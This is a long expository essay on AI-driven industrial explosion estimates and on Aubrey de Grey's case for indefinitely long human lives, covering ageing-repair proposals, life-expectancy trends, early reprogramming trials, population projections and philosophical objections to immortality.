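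The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this possibility famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed molecular assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. If each assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In less than two days the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

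Bacteria show that molecular machinery can copy itself, and some do so in well under an hour. But bacteria make a narrow range of materials, and only in suitable surroundings. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a general-purpose assembler could not work because its fingers would be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit around a single molecule and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. In later work he preferred fixed molecular production lines to free-floating replicators, though nobody has built either in the forty years since his first proposals.

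Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe a process that begins with ordinary factories and ends with nanotechnology. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They guess that better instructions would double each worker's productivity, better management would triple firms' productivity, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce, which together would raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Industry can then reproduce itself if all the factories together can make every part that they and the robots need, even if no single robot can copy itself. The third stage uses molecular machines, which can reproduce faster than larger machines because they are small.

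The loop requires machines that can do what human workers do, but it doesn't require a superhuman designer or research. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because people have ideas, whereas a robot workforce could keep doubling by repeating the same process. Better designs would shorten the doubling time.

### What sets the doubling time

For an economy of machines, the basic sum is short:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital) − yearly wear

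Suppose that $100 million worth of robots and factories produces $80 million worth of new equipment a year, while $10 million worth wears out. If the owners use all the output to expand, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If they sell half the output to consumers, the stock grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 32 months.

In a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar applied this reasoning to US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate the capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. They expect better management by AI to shorten this to about a year. As a check, they considered a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, working day and night. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but including the factories needed to make the robots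 brings the estimate back to roughly a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gets a similar answer from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a network can grow when all its output goes back into it. Binder applied this method to the 2017 tables, assuming that robots and computers replace every worker and that technology otherwise stays the same. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the results after allowing for poorer ores and the time needed to construct buildings.

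| Use of output | Equipment runs as in a national emergency | Equipment runs 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part goes to consumers | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The price of robots hardly affects how fast such an economy grows, because robots and computers are a small part of the capital it needs. Machinery, metals and construction matter far more. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy still doubles in just over two years with equipment running as it does today. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, and switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years.

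These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and robots. Getting there would take longer. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* shows that the length of this transition depends on how much of today's output people invest in the automated sector. One reader of Binder's first post doubted that chip production could double every year, because the factories are so complex and their equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a fairly small share of the physical capital required, and that a larger chip sector could compensate for its longer lead times. The tables can't settle this, because they list what chip factories buy and contain little information about how fast a few specialised suppliers can grow.

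Jones's weak links could limit growth here too. Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation, but points out that workers freed from other tasks could move to these. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Jones and Tonetti would not dispute that this limit would ease as machines took over the last tasks. A twentyfold increase would also be enormous by historical standards, even if growth stopped there.

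Robots would become cheaper to make with practice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from records of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, a middle value, and the first lasted 12 months, each doubling would be about a fifth shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into less than five years. This is hyperbolic growth again, with φ = 4/3.

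Physical limits would slow growth well before that. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that each use as much energy as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take 30 doublings, and on the same schedule the last would take about 11 hours. No factory can be built that quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days, which was exceptionally fast. Unless machines become much smaller or buildings much simpler, construction time will limit how short the doubling time can get, as training runs do for AI. Davidson and Hadshar think the shortest possible doubling time may be days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals grow from food that other organisms have made, so they are a generous comparison for an industry that has to start from ore.

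Another reader of Binder's post asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Much of the growth would consist of machines for making machines, which households would not need to buy. Somebody would still have to decide to keep building them, and the most likely motive is competition. If industry doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the rival's production.

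An industrial explosion would count as a jump in the growth rate. Whether it would also change the basic conditions of human life depends more on the replacement of human workers than on the doubling time. Binder notes that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given those people some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue already depend less on their people's consent, and full automation could put every government in the same position. That could happen whether the doubling time was one year or ten, and even if the machines were no more intelligent than the workers they replaced.

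## How medicine could make lives indefinitely long

Medicine might change a basic condition of human life by making lives indefinitely long, without greater-than-human intelligence or faster economic growth. De Grey thinks this would affect people more than superintelligent machines would. He argues that treatments wouldn't have to cure ageing completely, as long as better ones kept arriving before the people who took them grew frail.

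### Repairing damage

De Grey argues that metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, causes damage as a side effect, and that this damage eventually causes disease. In his 2009 talk on the Methuselarity, he explains why he thinks the usual approaches achieve so little. Treatments for the diseases of old age eventually fail because the underlying damage keeps building up. Trying to make metabolism less harmful means adjusting a system that nobody understands well, which may do more harm than good. De Grey would leave metabolism alone and periodically remove the damage. The body tolerates a good deal of damage before it fails, so there are decades in which to do this.

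De Grey compares the body to a car, which good maintenance can keep going far beyond its expected life. Most cars last about 15 years, but plenty of 50-year-old Volkswagen Beetles are still on American roads because their owners look after them unusually well. The comparison fits the brain less well, because a surgeon cannot stop it and replace any part, as a mechanic can with a car.

*Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006) lists seven kinds of damage and a repair for each.

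| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost or shrunken cells | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
| Worn-out cells that harm their neighbours | Destroy them |
| Mutations that cause cancer | Stop all cells from lengthening their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, so that tumours can't keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Make the 13 affected proteins from genes elsewhere in the cell |
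| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
| Waste between cells | Prompt the immune system to clear it |
| Unwanted chemical links that stiffen tissue | Drugs that break the links |

Some of these repairs are much more drastic than others. The cancer treatment, for example, would stop cells from lengthening their telomeres. Healthy stem cells also need to do this, so patients would need regular supplies of new ones. De Grey reported that many fellow specialists had signed a "highly negative" assessment of the programme in 2005, but he dismissed it as full of errors.

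He estimated that treatments able to halve each kind of damage would give about 30 more years of healthy life to people who otherwise had 25 years left. The treatments would first make these people biologically 15 to 20 years younger. The people would then age at about half the normal rate and return to their original biological age after 30 years. By then, researchers would have had three decades to improve the treatments, and the next version could repair some of the damage the first had missed.

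*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes the same idea in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they aged, a condition called longevity escape velocity. For example, suppose a 75-year-old has a 3% chance of dying within a year and a 76-year-old has a 3.3% chance. If death rates fall by 10% over the next year, the 75-year-old's risk on turning 76 will be 2.97%, slightly lower than it was at 75. De Grey compares this to someone who falls off a cliff wearing a jet pack and needs enough thrust to overcome gravity.

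Reaching this rate does not by itself make anyone's life long, because it only stops the risk of death from rising. Someone whose risk stays at 10% a year will live ten more years on average, while someone whose risk stays at 0.3% will live more than 300. People who are already frail would therefore gain little unless treatment also made them younger.

### Why the required pace falls

De Grey argues that researchers can succeed even if progress slows as they use up the easy repairs. In one example from the 2009 talk, the second round of treatment repairs only a third of the damage that was beyond repair 20 years earlier. The third round repairs a quarter of what was still beyond repair, and later rounds repair smaller and smaller fractions.

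A simple calculation illustrates why this could be enough, although it does not describe any real treatment. Suppose that damage builds up evenly and that treatments come at equal intervals. The first round repairs all the easy damage and none of the hard damage. If later rounds extend the repairs to a third, a quarter and a fifth of the hard damage still out of reach, the share beyond repair falls from 1 to 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, or 2/(k + 1) after round k. By then, the body has had k intervals in which to accumulate damage. The unrepaired stock, compared with its level after the first round, is therefore

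k × 2/(k + 1) = 2k/(k + 1)

This comes to 1.33 after two rounds, 1.5 after three, 1.82 after ten and 1.98 after a hundred. The stock left after treatment never reaches double its first level, no matter how many rounds follow.

The formula assumes that the first treatment comes after one interval, but someone who starts at 50 and is treated every 20 years already has two and a half intervals' worth of damage. This makes de Grey's task easier, because each new interval adds proportionally less damage. The table follows such a person, who gains one point of easy damage and one point of hard damage every year.

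| Age at treatment | Damage before and after, if treatment never improves | Damage before and after, if treatment improves as described |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 50 |
| 70 | 90 → 70 | 90 → 47 |
| 90 | 110 → 90 | 87 → 45 |
| 110 | 130 → 110 | 85 → 44 |
| 210 | 230 → 210 | 82 → 42 |

If the treatment never improves, damage returns to 100 points by age 85, a gain of 35 years, which is close to de Grey's estimate of 30. If it improves, the patient never again has as much damage as at 50. Another 20 years adds 40% to the hard damage a 50-year-old's body has produced, but only 4% to a 500-year-old's, so the treatment needs to improve less as the patient gets older.

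Progress can slow down, but it must continue for life to be indefinitely long. By the age of 990, the person in the table needs treatments that repair about 96% of the damage that was once beyond repair. If research stalled at 90%, the remaining 10% would add ten points of damage every century, so the person could still live a very long time, but not indefinitely.

The calculation also treats damage as a single total, whereas people usually die because one vital part fails. De Grey acknowledges in *Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity* (2007), a transcript of a talk, that for some parts of the problem "we are only as strong as our weakest link". If one kind of damage to the brain were always fatal by the age of 120, repairing everything else would not keep anyone alive past that age. Damage might also speed up as it accumulates, or take new forms at ages nobody has reached. De Grey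 expects some mutations to become a problem only when people are several times as old as anyone is today. Later rounds of treatment might therefore require new discoveries as well as better versions of known treatments.

De Grey expects steady improvement because other technologies advanced quickly after their first success. In the 2009 talk, he mentions a simulation in which people reached escape velocity even though treatments improved very slowly. He illustrates that pace with the gap between Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 and Concorde's first flight in 1969. But aviation is a mixed precedent, because Concorde stopped flying in 2003 without a successor. De Grey says such progress can gradually stop when people lose interest. He might reply that people would care more about staying alive than about crossing the Atlantic quickly, but their interest wouldn't guarantee that a repair is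 possible.

### Indefinite does not mean immortal

People who no longer aged could still die from accidents, violence or infections. If the risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 every year, the mean remaining life would be 1,000 years. The median would be about 693 years, because a minority of very long lives raises the mean.

| Yearly risk of death | Mean remaining life | Median remaining life | Chance of living another 1,000 years |
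|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 693 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 6,931 years | 90% |

De Grey's forecast of average lifespans above 1,000 years mostly requires people to keep the death rate of young adults as they age. An American in their mid-twenties today has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, and people whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,000 years on average.

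In 2009 de Grey estimated that causes other than ageing accounted for a third of deaths worldwide and a tenth in industrialised countries. He expected people to work much harder to prevent such deaths once ageing no longer killed them, and even imagined them defusing nearby supernovae within about 10,000 years. The table assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, but a single war or pandemic, which no treatment for ageing would prevent, could kill a large part of the population at once.

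### What life expectancy shows

Life expectancy is rising far too slowly at present. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* of the places where people live longest. Life expectancy at birth there had risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990, according to *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a news release from Olshansky's university, UIC. The data ended in 2019, so the rise was about 2.2 years per decade. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* puts the pace in 1990 at about 2.5 years per decade.

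A 65-year-old in a rich country now loses about nine months of remaining life expectancy for every year lived. To reach escape velocity at that age, medicine would have to add about nine months every year, or seven and a half years per decade.

Very long lives are also still rare. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports the study's estimate that 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 will reach 100. If life expectancy had risen as fast as believers in radical life extension hoped, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair points out that average life expectancy rose over the period while the maximum lifespan did not. The person with the longest confirmed lifespan died in 1997 at age 122.

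Life expectancy figures for a single year can mislead because they combine the death rates of people born at very different times. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) instead grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth and used six methods to forecast the deaths still to come. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. None of these groups is forecast to live to 100 on average.

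Most of the slowdown has little to do with ageing. In Switzerland, more than half of it occurs because deaths before the age of five are now so rare that few are left to prevent. Better survival after 60 added about 0.11 years per birth year in the earlier group and adds 0.09 in the forecast, so the gains in old age were small even when life expectancy was rising quickly. If death rates fall twice as fast as forecast, the gain after 60 rises to 0.21 years, but life expectancy still rises more slowly than it did for people born before 1939.

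The longest-lived populations also show little sign of having reached a fixed limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. By 2018–2019 the average yearly gain in life expectancy had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women, roughly half the 1990s figure. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, it stayed at about two and a half months for men and one and a half for women. Much of the slowdown elsewhere was associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. This suggests that many regions could still catch up, though even the leading regions would have to improve several times faster to reach escape velocity.

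These studies are strong evidence that ordinary medical progress won't make lives indefinitely long. They have much less bearing on de Grey's proposal, which depends on a kind of treatment that doesn't exist yet. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks treatments to slow ageing could break through it.

### Results in animals

Laboratory animals have responded far more strongly than people. The essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing one gene involved in insulin signalling can nearly double a worm's lifespan. But long-lived species may benefit much less. Animals that eat less usually live longer, and de Grey argued in 2006 that every species studied gains about the same amount, between six months and a year. He reasoned that evolution favoured mice that could delay ageing until food returned, because a year-long famine takes up much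 of a mouse's life, whereas humans live long enough to wait out a famine without delaying ageing.

Combining treatments is central to de Grey's plan because each repair deals with only one kind of damage. In 2025 the geneticist Linda Partridge and colleagues reported testing two drugs in mice. Rapamycin alone extended life by 15% to 20%, trametinib, a cancer drug, by 5% to 10%, and the two together by about 30%. This is encouraging because the benefits nearly added up. However, these drugs work by dampening the signals that tell cells to grow. They slow ageing but do not remove existing damage, so they are closer to the approach de Grey rejected than to the one he proposed.

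It also isn't clear what a 30% gain in mice would mean for people. If a mouse normally lives 27 months, the gain is about eight months. The same percentage of an 80-year human life would be 24 years. But if the drugs worked like a restricted diet and de Grey were right about diets, people might also gain only about eight months.

Irina Conboy and colleagues at Berkeley also published a test of two drugs in 2025, this time in mice that were already old and frail. Treated males lived 73% longer from the start of treatment than untreated ones, but their total lifespan was only 14% longer. Females gained no lasting benefit. Percentages of remaining life can make a late treatment look more powerful than it is, but they are still relevant to de Grey's argument, which requires treatments that work on people who have already aged.

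In 2004 de Grey had proposed a stricter test. Researchers would take healthy mice from a long-lived strain, begin treatment two thirds of the way through their normal lives, and triple the time they had left. A mouse that would normally live three years would then live five. De Grey thought success within ten years was highly likely if the work received perhaps $100 million a year. His programme never had that much money, and after ten years no one had produced such a mouse.

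### The first reprogramming trial

The most closely watched human trial tests partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic cell. A cell reprogrammed that far inside the body would stop doing its job and might form a tumour. Partial reprogramming uses some of the same genes for a limited time, in the hope that an old nerve cell, for example, will regain youthful abilities and remain a nerve cell.

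In 2020 the geneticist David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard reported that three of the genes could regenerate damaged optic nerves in mice and restore lost vision. Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, which secured approval in January for a first human trial (Fortune, 2026). As Ledford (2026) describes in *World-first*, a harmless virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, which gives doctors some control if anything goes wrong.

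The company announced in June 2026 that it had treated its first patient. In October it presented results from three people with glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) that each had received the lowest dose in one eye and that none had suffered a serious side effect by day 56. The company plans to treat up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with a disease in which the optic nerve loses its blood supply.

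Two improvements among three patients are weak evidence that the treatment works. The improvements were at individual points in a visual field test, and results in such tests vary between visits, partly because people get better with practice. The results are from day 56, when the planned eight weeks of doxycycline end, so they can't show whether any benefit lasts after the genes switch off.

Safety will take even longer to establish. Matt Kaeberlein, who works on preventing age-related disease, told Ledford that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high, and that the eye is a sensible place to start because problems there are less likely to be fatal. Some researchers fear that reprogramming could make cells cancerous, and the cancer might not become apparent for years. The neurobiologist Pete Williams questioned whether the treated cells are truly younger. A nerve cell might recover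 from an injury without becoming younger in other ways, and making cells in the eye younger would not help the heart. The company's chief scientist said it was not yet looking at "whole-body rejuvenation".

If the treatment succeeds, de Grey's list of damage may need revision. Life Biosciences says the treatment targets a root cause of ageing, epigenetic changes, which are changes in the chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses. De Grey's seven categories include such changes only where they lead to cancer, because he thought the others built up too slowly to matter within a normal lifetime. An additional cause of ageing would make the first round of treatment harder, although a repair that reset many cells at once might be simpler than seven separate ones.

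### Whether AI would change the timetable

De Grey has always given wide ranges for his forecasts. In 2004 he wrote that effective human treatments were probably at least 25 years away and possibly 100. In the 2006 talk he put the chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years (about 2031 to 2036) at 50%, if the early research was well funded. He also suggested that intelligent machines might speed up the development of life-extending medicine.

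Others now make much more confident forecasts because they expect AI to speed up research. Kurzweil told the *Guardian* in 2024 that he expected longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years and that people might then reach escape velocity, though he said there was no guarantee that this was biologically possible.

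Amodei calls a doubling of human lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. The comparison is weak because, as he acknowledges, much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. His better argument is that AI would do the work of biologists, including inventing new methods and directing experiments, rather than only analysing their data.

AI could help, for example, to choose which treatments to combine. Seven treatments, each given at one of three doses or not at all, can be combined in 16,384 ways. Testing every combination on 50 mice would take more than 800,000 mice. An AI system that could reliably predict the best 20 combinations would reduce this to 1,000. But it would need good data on how the treatments interact, and some of that data would have to come from experiments.

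Even perfect analysis can't shorten experiments that have to wait for animals to age. In de Grey's test, mice with one year left to live would have to survive for three, so a successful experiment would take three years however quickly AI designed it. Human trials are a larger problem. Suppose a new treatment takes four years to design and eight to test. If AI made the design instantaneous, the process would still take eight years, making it only one and a half times as fast. To be ten times as fast, design and testing together would have to take about 14 months.

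Amodei anticipates this objection and doesn't expect biology to move a hundred or a thousand times faster, partly because cells and animals take time to respond. But he argues that trials are often slow because most drugs have small effects, which are hard to detect. A trial could show sooner that a very effective treatment works. Suppose 10,000 people aged about 70 receive a treatment and 10,000 do not. If 2% of the untreated group die within a year and the treatment halves the risk, about 200 untreated people and 100 treated people will die. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference, so researchers would not have to wait decades to learn that the treatment saves lives. They would still need more time to learn whether the benefit lasts, or whether the treatment causes cancer ten years later.

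Amodei suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable measure of ageing, such as a blood test that shows within months whether a treatment is working. This would make each round of research much shorter. But a treatment might improve the test result without affecting ageing, so researchers can only trust the test after confirming that people whose results improve go on to live longer and healthier lives, which takes years. Old blood samples from people whose later health is known would help, though a test that predicts death in untreated people may not measure the effect of a new treatment.

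These delays make Kurzweil's date look very unlikely. As of late 2026, the leading reprogramming trial had reported on three people, each treated in one eye, and no treatment had been proven to rejuvenate a whole human body. Escape velocity could in principle arrive before anyone could confirm it, because a person's true life expectancy depends partly on treatments that do not yet exist. But for Kurzweil's date to hold, the first treatments would still have to be in use and working within a few years.

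The same delays matter much less for de Grey's mechanism. Once a first set of treatments has given people 20 or 30 more years, an eight-year trial leaves time to test the next set, and the pace of improvement they need then falls. AI would therefore make the most difference before the first treatments arrive, when each year of delay leaves more people too frail to benefit. By de Grey's estimate, ageing kills about 100,000 people a day.

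## Whether indefinite lives would be a break in history

In a 2009 talk, "The Singularity and the Methuselarity", de Grey compared the arrival of superintelligence with the end of ageing, which he called the Methuselarity. He said the singularity would be more dramatic technologically, because machines would improve faster and faster, while the Methuselarity would only keep people as they are, and medical progress could even slow down afterwards. But he thought the Methuselarity would be the more dramatic change for people. Computers already blend into daily life so well that their users hardly think of them as computers, and he expected them to blend in further before reaching human-level intelligence. Lifespans, by contrast, would go from rising very gradually to being indefinite "just like that".

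The argument depends on a threshold rate of medical progress, near which slightly faster progress makes the difference between an expected death and an indefinite life. A 60-year-old might have a 1% risk of dying this year, and without medical progress that risk would rise by 10% with each year of age.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Time by which the person has an even chance of having died |
|---|---|
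| None | 21 years |
| 5% | 32 years |
| 9% | 67 years |
| 10% | 119 years |

Going from 9% to 10% adds more than half a century. De Grey is therefore right that small differences near the threshold matter a great deal, although the curve, while steep, has no jump.

According to The New Atlantis (2009), he told the audience that this meant the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be born within about 20 years of the first to reach 150, and the first to reach a million within a couple of years of the first to reach 1,000. But living a million years would take much more than a cure for ageing. For even one person in ten billion to live that long, the yearly risk of death would have to be about 1 in 43,000, far below the risk young adults face now.

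### Whether the machines would stay in the background

De Grey's ranking also assumes that superintelligent machines would be friendly. In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, an essay for the website Edge, de Grey (2009) expects them to coordinate other technologies and protect people from dangers such as asteroids. He calls it unlikely that the new technologies will "wipe us all out", but gives no reason.

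Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to keep a machine safely obedient would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. He considered human extinction possible, and suggested that it might not be the most frightening outcome, since minds much like ours might end up as components in other devices. Even if he was wrong about competition, a cure for ageing would benefit nobody if the machines turned out to be hostile, so the ranking depends on how they would behave.

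Friendly machines could also have a large effect without drawing much attention. Most people rarely think about the electricity grid, yet little in a modern city works without it. If machines ran medicine and flood defences and decided which risks to tackle first, they would be making choices that governments make now, even if daily life felt much the same. De Grey measures an event by how different it feels to the people living through it, which is a reasonable way to judge its importance to them but could easily miss a change in who makes the decisions.

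The two events may not be separate. De Grey thinks superintelligent computers might produce the treatments that end ageing, in which case longer lives would be part of the computers' effect on people.

### How many people there would be

Ageing causes most deaths in rich countries, so ending it might lead to overcrowding. In 2010 the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population, about 9 million in 2005, a hundred years ahead. *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, by the philosopher Max More, sets out their scenarios.

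| Scenario | Change from 2005 to 2105 | Population in 2105 |
|---|---|---|
| No new treatment | Down by a third | 6 million |
| A tenth of people stop ageing | −28% | 6.5 million |
| A tenth at first, then another 1% each year until only 5% refuse | −13.5% | 7.8 million |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% | 11 million |
| After 60, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | +22% | 11 million |
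| The same, starting at 40 | +47% | 13.2 million |

If everyone stopped ageing at 60, the median lifespan would rise from 84 to 134 years for men and from 88 to 180 for women. Sweden's population would be 22% larger in 2105 than in 2005, which More, who supports life extension, takes as evidence that population is a weak objection to it. But the 2105 population would be 11 million, 83% more than the 6 million expected without the treatment.

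Sweden's population has grown rather than declined as projected. It was about 10.6 million in October 2024, according to *The healthcare system in Sweden*, up nearly 18% in two decades without any treatment for ageing. *Against the grain*, a study of Swedish life expectancy, shows that migrants and their children account for this growth. The rest of the population shrank by about 1% between 2005 and 2019. Migration can therefore change a country's population as much in 20 years as the end of ageing would in 100, although this comparison is of little use for predicting what would happen if ageing stopped.

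In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the Gavrilovs explain the slow growth. If women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit even when very few people die. If a generation of 1 million people never died and each generation had 1.5 children per woman, the next generation would number 750,000, the one after that 562,500, and the total would never exceed 4 million. The limit is very sensitive to family size. At 1.9 children per woman, it would be 20 million, and the total would pass 8 million after ten generations.

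People who stayed young might also start second families. If every woman had one child per century and hardly anyone died, the population would grow by about 0.5% a year and double every 140 years, with no upper limit. A lifetime average below two children is a safe assumption for Sweden over the next hundred years, but not for people who remain fertile for centuries.

*Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues, 2015) modelled how the world's population would change if treatments nearly eliminated death from most causes. By 2100 there would be about 12 billion people if women had one child each, and 20 billion if they had three (Pomerleau, *What happens when we defeat aging*, 2015). If they had 1.9, there would be 14.8 billion, compared with 10.1 billion if people went on ageing (Fight Aging!, *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible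 Senescence*, 2015).

De Grey, whose foundation sponsored the study, wrote that the plausible path "only rather modestly exceeds" the one without treatment. Pomerleau doubted that "modestly" was fair, and an extra 47% is a lot of people to feed. In the model, hunger stays about as common as it was in 2015, whereas without treatment it would fall sharply. But world population doubled between 1975 and 2023, so growth on this scale would not be new.

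In some countries, longer lives would mainly slow population decline. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* calculates how large populations would be in 2050 if countries matched Japan's death rates. Bulgaria, which had 6.9 million people in 2021, would have 6.3 million rather than the 5.5 million that the United Nations expects. If births rose immediately to replacement level instead, it would have 5.9 million.

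### Fewer newcomers

The mix of ages would change far more than the total population. To keep its population level, a country of 10 million with a yearly death risk of 1 in 1,000 could have only 10,000 births a year. Children under 18 would then make up less than 2% of the population, compared with about a fifth in Sweden today. Half the adults alive at any time would still be alive nearly 700 years later.

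Every society so far has relied on death and old age to make room for younger people. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, thinks this turnover is valuable in itself. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, he argues that most people lose their fresh view of the world and their higher ambitions simply by living a long time, however healthy they are, so hope and boldness have to come from the young. Kass can't know that health makes no difference, because everyone he has observed growing old also had an ageing brain. But even if people stayed mentally young, someone who had run a university department for 200 years might have little reason to retire.

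People could also accumulate wealth for longer. At 2% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $380 million in 300 years. If each owner dies after 30 years and splits the money equally between two heirs, 1,024 people have about $371,000 each after ten rounds of inheritance. A single owner who never aged would have it all. Many fortunes disappear through spending and bad investments, though, and governments could tax large ones more heavily. Some families and foundations already keep wealth for centuries, so laws would affect how concentrated wealth becomes at least as much as lifespans would.

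Laws can also limit how long leaders stay in office, but only where leaders obey them. The death of a dictator has often given a country its first chance to change in decades. If dictators did not age, that chance might not come for centuries unless someone removed them by force.

The division between people who had the treatment and people who did not could be worse. Kass mentions the fear that the world would split into mortal and immortal as well as rich and poor. Hughes and colleagues give this some support, finding that poorer economies might be unable to afford to treat all their adults without large transfers from richer ones. Even if the treatment stayed expensive for only 30 years, a great many people would die who could have lived for centuries.

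People who could live indefinitely would have to plan their lives differently. Hughes and colleagues conclude that societies could pay for such long lives only by virtually abolishing retirement, unless new technology greatly raised production. People might have several careers, or return to education at 90. Hayflick, a specialist in ageing, warns that slowing or stopping it would affect virtually every human institution, and that people who hope for this rarely discuss the consequences.

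De Grey suggested that people might also become more averse to risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death reduces expected life by about a week for somebody with 20 years left, but by a year for somebody with 1,000 years left. Activities such as motorcycling would then look far less attractive. Yet young adults already have many more years to lose than pensioners and are not known to take fewer risks, so behaviour might change less than the arithmetic implies.

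### Whether an endless life stays human

Philosophers have mostly asked whether an endless life would be worth living, but their answers also bear on whether the person living it would stay the same. In *The Makropulos case* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that it is good that people are not immortal. The title refers to a character in a play by Karel Čapek who took an elixir and has been 42 for 300 years. Everything bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies.

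Williams thought her boredom was not peculiar to her character. In his view, people have a reason to stay alive because of what he called categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. A desire for lunch, by contrast, matters only to someone who will be alive anyway. If a person's character stays fixed, everything that could matter to them will eventually have happened. If their character keeps changing to make room for new desires, it is doubtful whether the person who enjoys the later centuries is the one who wanted to live that long.

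The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music and sex, which people can keep enjoying if they leave enough time in between. Fischer distinguished these from self-exhausting pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can and having no wish to do it again. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his conclusion that a life with enough repeatable pleasures could stay worthwhile forever.

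Fischer also thought that Williams set the standard too high by asking for something that would make boredom "unthinkable". As Burley (2009) explains the objection, nobody demands this of an 80-year life, so there is no reason to demand it of an endless one. The objection is convincing against the strongest version of Williams's claim, but it leaves open whether boredom would become much more common after several centuries, which no one has lived long enough to test.

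Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) argue that Williams's supporters treat worthwhile projects like books in a large library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish, even though people keep writing new books. Their paper, *Immortality and Boredom*, also distinguishes desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people. Somebody who wants their child to enjoy an ice cream isn't seeking another pleasure for themselves, and may want the same for a grandchild. People in an ageless society would have fewer children to care about, but they would still have friends and strangers.

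Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's view, arguing that some people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy immortality but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet would be serious if it were irrevocable, but de Grey's treatments would need repeating every couple of decades, so anyone who tired of life could stop them and grow old.

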